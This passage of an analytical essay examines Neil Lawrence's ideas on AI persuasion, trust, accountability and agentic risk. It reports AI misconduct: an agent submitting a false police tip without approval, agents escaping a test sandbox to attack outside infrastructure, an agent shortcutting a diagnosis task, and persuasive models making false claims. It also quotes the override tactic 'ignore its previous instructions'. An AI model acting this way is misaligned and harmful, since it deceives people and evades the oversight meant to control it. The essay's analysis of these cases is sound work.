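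The restriction changed the length, speed and content of messages together, so human likeness may still contribute to persuasion. But the number of checkable factual claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12, and this number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across the human and AI groups.

This points to the other half of Lawrence's theory, the gap in bandwidth. The debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. At Lawrence's 12 bits a word, the debaters sent about 400 bits a minute and the AI could send more than 200,000. Readers could not read nearly that fast, but they can read much faster than a debater can type. The debaters were locked in, much as Lawrence says people are. Even after coaching, they made fewer than five checkable claims per conversation, about an eighth of the full-speed AI's 37.

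Lawrence's human-analogue machine is still part of the explanation, because the points have to reach people in a form they can use. In an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 British adults, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A machine that can follow and answer a person's objections uses its bandwidth more effectively than a leaflet does.

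In the same experiments, giving models information about someone's views and background so they could tailor their arguments added only 0.43 points on average. Lawrence's System Zero warning was about algorithms that exploit detailed records of individuals, so this is some evidence against applying it directly to chatbots. However, a company with years of someone's private conversations would have far more information to use. Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked best. Telling them to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw people out with sympathetic questions, worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive.

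### Information or manipulation

Manipulation gets around a person's judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Changing someone's mind with accurate information is not manipulation, even when a machine does it very efficiently. The experiments contain both, and the proportions depend on how people set up the model.

Across the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims appear to be a by-product, since a model that Hackenburg and colleagues told to invent its information made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

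Whether a high volume of claims is manipulative depends on why it persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations in the 2026 paper. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. The first two are ordinary persuasion, provided the claims are true. The third is the sort of cognitive foible Lawrence has in mind. The data are consistent with all three explanations.

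In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers. Neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable when the researchers offered a new £1 bonus four and a half months later. The AI's effect on policy views shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. One conversation therefore had little lasting effect, but many people now talk to these systems every day, and the experiments do not show what repeated conversations would do.

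These experiments also don't show whether flattery raises trust, because none of them compared a flattering model with a frank one. People said they felt less understood by the slowed AI and enjoyed talking to it less, but those ratings fell only about half as far as their ratings of its arguments. ChatGPT's advice to itself in Finland suggests that constant approval may reveal that a speaker is a machine, but a person can recognise a flatterer and still enjoy talking to it.

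### Learning how far to trust

A hopeful reply to Lawrence is that people will adjust. They learned to be wary of spam, and they may learn to match their trust in a chatbot to its reliability on the task at hand.

Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made judges consistently better at spotting them. Judges who used certain tactics, such as typing nonsense or telling the other party to ignore its previous instructions, got better results. People could perhaps learn these tactics, though the judges who used them may simply have been more skilful to begin with. In Finland, too, asking questions aimed at the known limits of language models tended to work better than paying attention to style.

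Judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The Finnish judges did slightly better than chance when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, but those who used this approach were less sure of their final answers. In the American test, students had some idea of how accurate they had been, while the online participants had none.

Spotting a machine is only part of the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Their own data come closer to measuring calibrated trust. If people trusted their partners appropriately, they should have been more suspicious of those who made more false claims. But the correlation between a partner's share of false claims and people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05. This result supports Lawrence's first warning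 better than anything in his own paper, though it applies to human persuaders as well as to machines.

Knowledge of the subject may help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. A more promising approach is to give people a way to check claims outside the conversation, as the Equational Theories project did. No program can prove a claim about immigration or housing the way Lean proves a theorem, but the 2025 experiments used a language model with web search to score factual claims, and its scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). A reader could use such a tool during a conversation and follow its sources, which is more practical than judging 37 claims by how honest the machine sounds.

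## The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios in deployed systems

In Lawrence's optimistic scenario, human-analogue machines sit between people and digital computers, so that someone who can't program can still direct a computer and question its answers. A language model that checks another model's claims would do a small part of this job. In his pessimistic scenario, the same machines undermine people's autonomy and culture. Lawrence describes both scenarios in *AI and Security*, where he calls steering between them the major challenge and refers readers to pages 358–359 and 365–368 of his book.

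### A computer that anyone can direct

Most people use a computer through buttons and menus that someone else designed. With a language model, they can ask for something no designer thought of. In *AGI*, a podcast interview about the book, Lawrence told Koetsier that this gives ordinary people access to the computer "in a way that isn't mediated by a big tech company". He thinks this access would transform society even if nobody improved the models. He wants a teacher in Quebec to be able to carry out an idea that suits only French-speaking pupils, without waiting for Google to take an interest in the province.

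Lawrence also hopes these machines could convey uncertainty the way people do. Probabilities confuse most people, and he gives the prosecutor's fallacy as an example. Suppose one innocent person in a million would match the DNA from a crime scene. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by telling the jury that a matching defendant has only a one in a million chance of being innocent. In a country of 60 million, about 60 innocent people would match, so the match alone is weak evidence against any one of them. A good human adviser would say that the DNA could belong to any of about 60 people and ask what other evidence the police have. A machine that had learned how people talk about doubt might do the same.

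His example of such a conversation comes from robotics. In *Inner Monologue* (2023), Huang, Xia, Xiao and colleagues used a language model to plan a robot's actions. After each step, the model received a text description of whether the step had worked and what was in view, and it changed the plan if necessary. It could also ask a person for help. This was an early example of what agents now do routinely when they read an error message and try again. The example gives little support to the point about uncertainty, though, because reporting that a step has failed is different from telling someone beforehand how likely it is to fail.

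His third hope concerns "intellectual debt", Jonathan Zittrain's term for relying on a system that works but that nobody can explain. Zittrain blames the obscurity of individual machine learning models. Lawrence thinks engineers can mostly manage a single model by monitoring and retraining it, and he worries more about how companies build large systems. They divide the work among teams that each look after one part, so nobody looks after the whole. Eventually one veteran engineer understands better than anyone else how the parts fit together, and nobody dares change anything without asking that engineer. Lawrence calls this person Lancelot, after King Arthur's most trusted knight.

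By June 2026, Lawrence was suggesting in *Agentic AI and Security* that agents could reduce this debt. He doesn't explain how, but an agent could presumably read all the code and answer the questions that now go to Lancelot. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so an agent that explains a company's software may be unable to show how it reached its answers.

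### Building and asking without training

Some evidence on the optimistic scenario comes from companies that have tried it. In *You cannot send an AI agent to jail*, Sadki (2026) reports a account given at the Agentic AI Summit in Berkeley that August by Sunita Verma, chief technology officer of the software company Ironclad. Verma said that after a 20-day training programme and a company hackathon, every part of the business was building with AI, but two months later the company was delivering no faster. She blamed the unchanged parts of the process, which had become the bottleneck.

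This is one executive's account of one company, with no comparison group. It fits Lawrence's prediction that staff outside engineering would start building things, but it does not measure the quality of what they built. Verma also identified a drawback of the interface. Errors in earlier technologies were obvious, but people who talk to a machine in their own language feel that they already know what they are doing and may not realise that they need to check the result.

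Checking an agent's work is hard even for professionals. Rahul Krishna of IBM told the summit about a test in which agents moved business applications to new software. Experts had moved 38 applications by hand to establish the right answers. The agents looked very good when judged by whether their code compiled into a runnable program, but only 2% to 14% of their versions behaved exactly like the originals. A programmer can write further tests, but someone who can't read code can check little beyond whether the program seems to work.

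Lawrence's own practice offers a partial remedy. He told Hg's *Skin in the game*, an investment firm's podcast, that he agrees a written plan with his coding assistant before it writes anything, because otherwise it goes off into fantasies about what to create. He has since built a framework around this idea. Lawrence (2026) explains in *Neil Lawrence's Talks* that AI makes documents easy to produce and misunderstandings hard to fix, so it is better to catch a misunderstanding while it is still a line in a document. A person without technical training could read such a plan and object to it, but would still have to trust that the code follows it.

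People without technical training can also find faults that engineers miss. An Uber AI agent scored over 95% in tests before the company tried it on real customers. While one customer was booking a ride to San Francisco airport, somebody in the background said they wanted pizza, and the agent began rerouting the customer to the nearest pizza place. According to Sadki, Uber found the problem only because non-engineers were helping to evaluate the system. This is a modest success for the optimistic scenario, though Uber had invited those people to question the system.

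Asking a factual question takes less skill than building software, but the person asking still has to know when to doubt the answer. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, just before the US midterms, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

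The test shows why Lawrence's hope about uncertainty matters. A voter who knows that a chatbot is right nine times in ten still has to work out which answers are wrong, and would need the chatbot to indicate when an answer might be. The test can't show whether anyone missed a vote or how often the chatbots expressed doubt.

### Capturing attention

Lawrence bases his pessimistic scenario partly on the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 observation that abundant information makes attention scarce, because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. *Leadership and AI*, Lawrence's slides for a business school class in Rome, adds that people will never stop being interested in other people and that organisations will keep trying to capture their attention. Social media companies had to do this with posts made by real people, but a company with a human-analogue machine can produce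 something like human companionship on demand and shape it to keep each customer talking.

Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions, came close to this description. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026) that the company announced its bankruptcy on October 12, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. State attorneys general then tried to stop the company from selling users' conversations, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of its former value, subject to court approval. In announcing the auction, Character.AI said that the service would keep running and that user data would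 move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

The lawsuits make allegations, which can't show how often such a service harms its users or whether it caused these deaths. The bankruptcy doesn't show that the company manipulated anyone either. The sale is better evidence for Lawrence's concern about control. People confided in what felt like a character, but a company held the record of what they said, and that record could pass to an owner they hadn't chosen.

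The damage to culture that Lawrence fears would be slower. He told Koetsier that people who built steam engines worried about exploding boilers and could not have known what burning coal would do to the climate. He thinks machines that take over too many decisions may damage customs that work for reasons nobody fully understands, just as people have damaged ecosystems. None of these cases can test that claim, because the damage would take many years to appear.

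### Who controls the interface

Lawrence thinks the outcome depends largely on who controls the interface and whether a person remains accountable for what the interface does. On control, he told Koetsier that fair access to the technology was key, and he called the UK's new law on competition in digital markets more important than the regulations that made headlines. He compares software that one company distributes everywhere to Britain's elms, which spread as near-identical copies and grew quickly before one disease killed almost all of them.

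Lawrence's claim that language models free people from the big technology companies is only half right, because most people reach a language model through a company's service, and the company decides what the model will do. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Berkeley summit that his team had used two leading closed models to look for security flaws in software for running agents. Both refused to continue past a certain point, and the team finished with models whose weights anyone can download. The refusals may have been sensible, since the same help would be useful to an attacker. But the companies decided when their models would stop helping, and Ng's team could finish only because other developers had made theirs available to download.

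### Who answers for the machine

The second condition is the main subject of Lawrence's recent talks. He told Koetsier about a rule in the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi that sent a difficult case to the river, so that the judge could not be blamed for the verdict. "AI is the river god", he said. A human judge who decides badly can lose their reputation, and Lawrence wants people who make serious decisions to face that risk. Likewise, he objected when his coding assistant listed "AI Assistants" as the author of a plan, because he would have to answer for any mistakes.

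Lawrence's main example of failure is the Horizon scandal. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in 1999. He says neither organisation could control it. When the system made errors, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters who ran its branches, and over the next two decades courts sent some of them to prison. In *Leadership and AI*, he concludes that organisations should never treat an algorithm's output as infallible, and should make sure that people can question and override it.

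Horizon shows that accountability can go badly wrong even when there are people to hold to account, although it contained no language model and so can't show what is new about human-analogue machines. The sub-postmasters were accountable in the way Lawrence says a machine can't be, since they could lose their jobs and go to jail, but they had no power to inspect or correct the system whose records were used to accuse them. A company that puts an employee's name on an agent's decisions could repeat this mistake while appearing to follow his advice.

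Lawrence seems aware of the danger. In his talk at the Berkeley summit, *Viable Systems, Judgment, and AI Safety*, he described AI safety as "an accountability problem" (Lawrence, 2026). He told the audience that computers are good at accounting, but nobody can jail, embarrass or sack one. According to Sadki, he also said it would be disastrous to tell people to sign off a system they had never seen before and did not understand.

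He supported this with the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Roughly, it holds that anything that regulates a system well must act as a model of that system. Lawrence inferred that people who delegate authority need a good model of whoever receives it. Someone who sends an intern for coffee can be confident that the intern won't hack the National Security Agency to find the best recipe. Lawrence said "you are stuffed" with a model too large to understand.

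That goes too far if understanding means knowing how the model works inside, because patients don't understand their doctors that way either. A good model of what an agent will do may be enough, but good results alone don't provide one. Emily Zhu of Scale AI told the summit about an agent that was supposed to identify kidney failure from laboratory measurements of creatinine. It read the diagnosis in the doctors' notes instead. An accuracy score would not have revealed this, and the agent would be of little use for a patient who hadn't yet been diagnosed.

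### Agentic debt

Agents make accountability harder because they act in many small steps. A speaker from the investment company Vanguard said at the summit that if each step is right 95% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, the chance of getting ten steps right is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Lawrence uses the term "agentic debt" for the risk that builds up when people delegate without clear limits. He asks who or what can cause which action, on what evidence, and how anyone would recover from a mistake. In *Agentic AI and Security*, he explains that routine work in an organisation includes small human judgements that nobody has written down. For example, an experienced security team knows which alarms are usually harmless. A company that automates the routine without first recording those judgements loses them, and may not notice until something goes wrong.

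At a Trent AI staff meeting in March, Lawrence (2026) proposed as a remedy that each task given to an agent have a time limit. Before time ran out, the agent would have to submit a result with evidence, give a partial answer with caveats, or say "I don't know" and pass the decision to a person. He would adjust the limits by comparing the disruption of interrupting people with the harm caused by mistakes.

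Checking with a person is worthwhile whenever the probability of a mistake is above c/C, where c is the cost of the check and C is the cost of a mistake that the person would catch. If a check costs £20 and a mistake costs £10,000, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above one in 500. Lawrence says that language models are poor judges of their own limits, so few agents could apply such a rule reliably. A time limit will stop an agent that gets stuck, but not one that is quick, confident and wrong. His other proposals matter more for that second kind of agent. They require evidence before an agent acts and a person's approval before it does anything irreversible.

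Lawrence co-founded Trent AI, so he has a commercial interest in customers believing this warning, though that does not make it wrong. He describes the company's product as a "judgement layer" that works out which risks matter. In the same notes, he says an organisation's judgement is in the heads of experienced people. The company is therefore selling an automated version of something he says is dangerous to automate carelessly.

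A real case fits the warning well. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that in July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the case in a report on unintended actions by its models during evaluations and internal use. The company called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

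The false tip answers Lawrence's questions about delegation, though one case can't show how often agents do such things. The model could submit a form to the police without anyone's approval, and recovery began only weeks later. The police held the company responsible, as Lawrence would want, but this didn't prevent the tip. If the model's developer took that long to detect and report the problem, a small business running its own agent might never find out.

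### The objection about loss of control

Both of Lawrence's scenarios treat the machine as a tool that serves either the person using it or the company that owns it. Critics worried about highly capable AI would add a third, in which a system pursues goals that neither the user nor the owner chose and resists attempts to stop it. In September 2026, after "a slew of doomsday headlines", Lawrence was the guest on the Health Foundation's podcast *Should we worry about AI in health care?*, which discussed how worried people should be. He had answered the critics' objection in earlier interviews.

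He told Koetsier that artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do whatever human intelligence can, is "kind of nonsense". Nobody can build the best general vehicle, because a bicycle and a spy plane suit different purposes, and he thinks intelligence involves similar trade-offs. He also said the idea of existential risk combines two problems, extreme concentrations of power and decisions made without people. He thinks concentrated power is already harmful and would make society so fragile that it would break down before the more dramatic danger arrived.

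Lawrence told Hg that agency requires exposure to the vulnerabilities that people share, and that the idea of a computer taking over everything was "simply absurd". He also argued that technology companies promote talk of superintelligence to protect their businesses. Ng made a related accusation in Berkeley, where he said he had heard executives mislead regulators about safety to get rules that suited them.

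These replies are weaker than the rest of Lawrence's case. A system doesn't have to be the best at everything to be dangerous, and a warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. His point about agency depends on how he defines it. A machine with no reputation or freedom to lose may lack agency in his sense, but it can still act. At the summit where Lawrence spoke, Dawn Song of Berkeley reported that agents taking a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and attacked other organisations' infrastructure. Such an attack falls far short of taking over society, but the agents didn't need a stake in society to carry it out.

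Lawrence's argument about accountability gives the critics some support. If society controls people partly through what they have to lose, it has less control over a machine that has nothing to lose.

Lawrence does fear a different loss of control, in which people give it away a little at a time. In *Leading with AI*, he warned that people who hand decisions to machines they don't understand "lose control over our destiny". His remedy is for people to stop giving control away or to take it back, but his critics doubt that a highly capable system would let them.
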